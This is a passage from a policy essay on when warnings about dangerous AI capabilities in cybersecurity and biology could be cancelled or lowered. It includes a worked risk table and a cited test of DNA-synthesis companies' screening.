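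The simplest reason to end an alert is that it was wrong. If better tests show that the model lacks the ability, the issuer should cancel the alert and explain the mistake.

If the alert was right, its level can be lowered only when the same ability does less harm. This is most plausible in cybersecurity. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. If defenders use that advantage to find and fix the flaws a model can exploit, the model becomes less dangerous even though it hasn't changed. A hospital that has installed the fixes could reasonably end its alert while another that hasn't stays on alert, much as a tornado watch can end in one county and continue in the next.

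Biology is slower, but the same reasoning applies. In its June policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) called for investment that makes a biological or cyber attack harder to carry out and easier to recover from "wherever the capability originates". That condition matters because a developer's safeguards protect people only from its own model.

In the earlier invented example, 50 groups a year each have an added 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out a major attack, and the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year.

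| Situation | Added chance of an attack per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1 in 2,000 | No |
| The developer's safeguards stop 90% of attempts | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| Someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model | 1 in 2,000 | No |
| The weights are public, but DNA companies' checks stop 90% of attempts | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |

The warning would end, return and end again, even though the capability stayed the same. If newer models doubled each group's chance of success every year, the risk would be back at the limit after one year.

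Officials could lower a warning on these grounds only if they tested the defenses as regularly as developers test models. Such testing is possible. In 2023 a team at MIT tested the checks at 38 DNA companies by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 companies shipped them. Checks may have improved since then, but if they stopped only 2 attempts in 38, the yearly chance in the example would fall from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 2,100, and officials would have to keep the warning.
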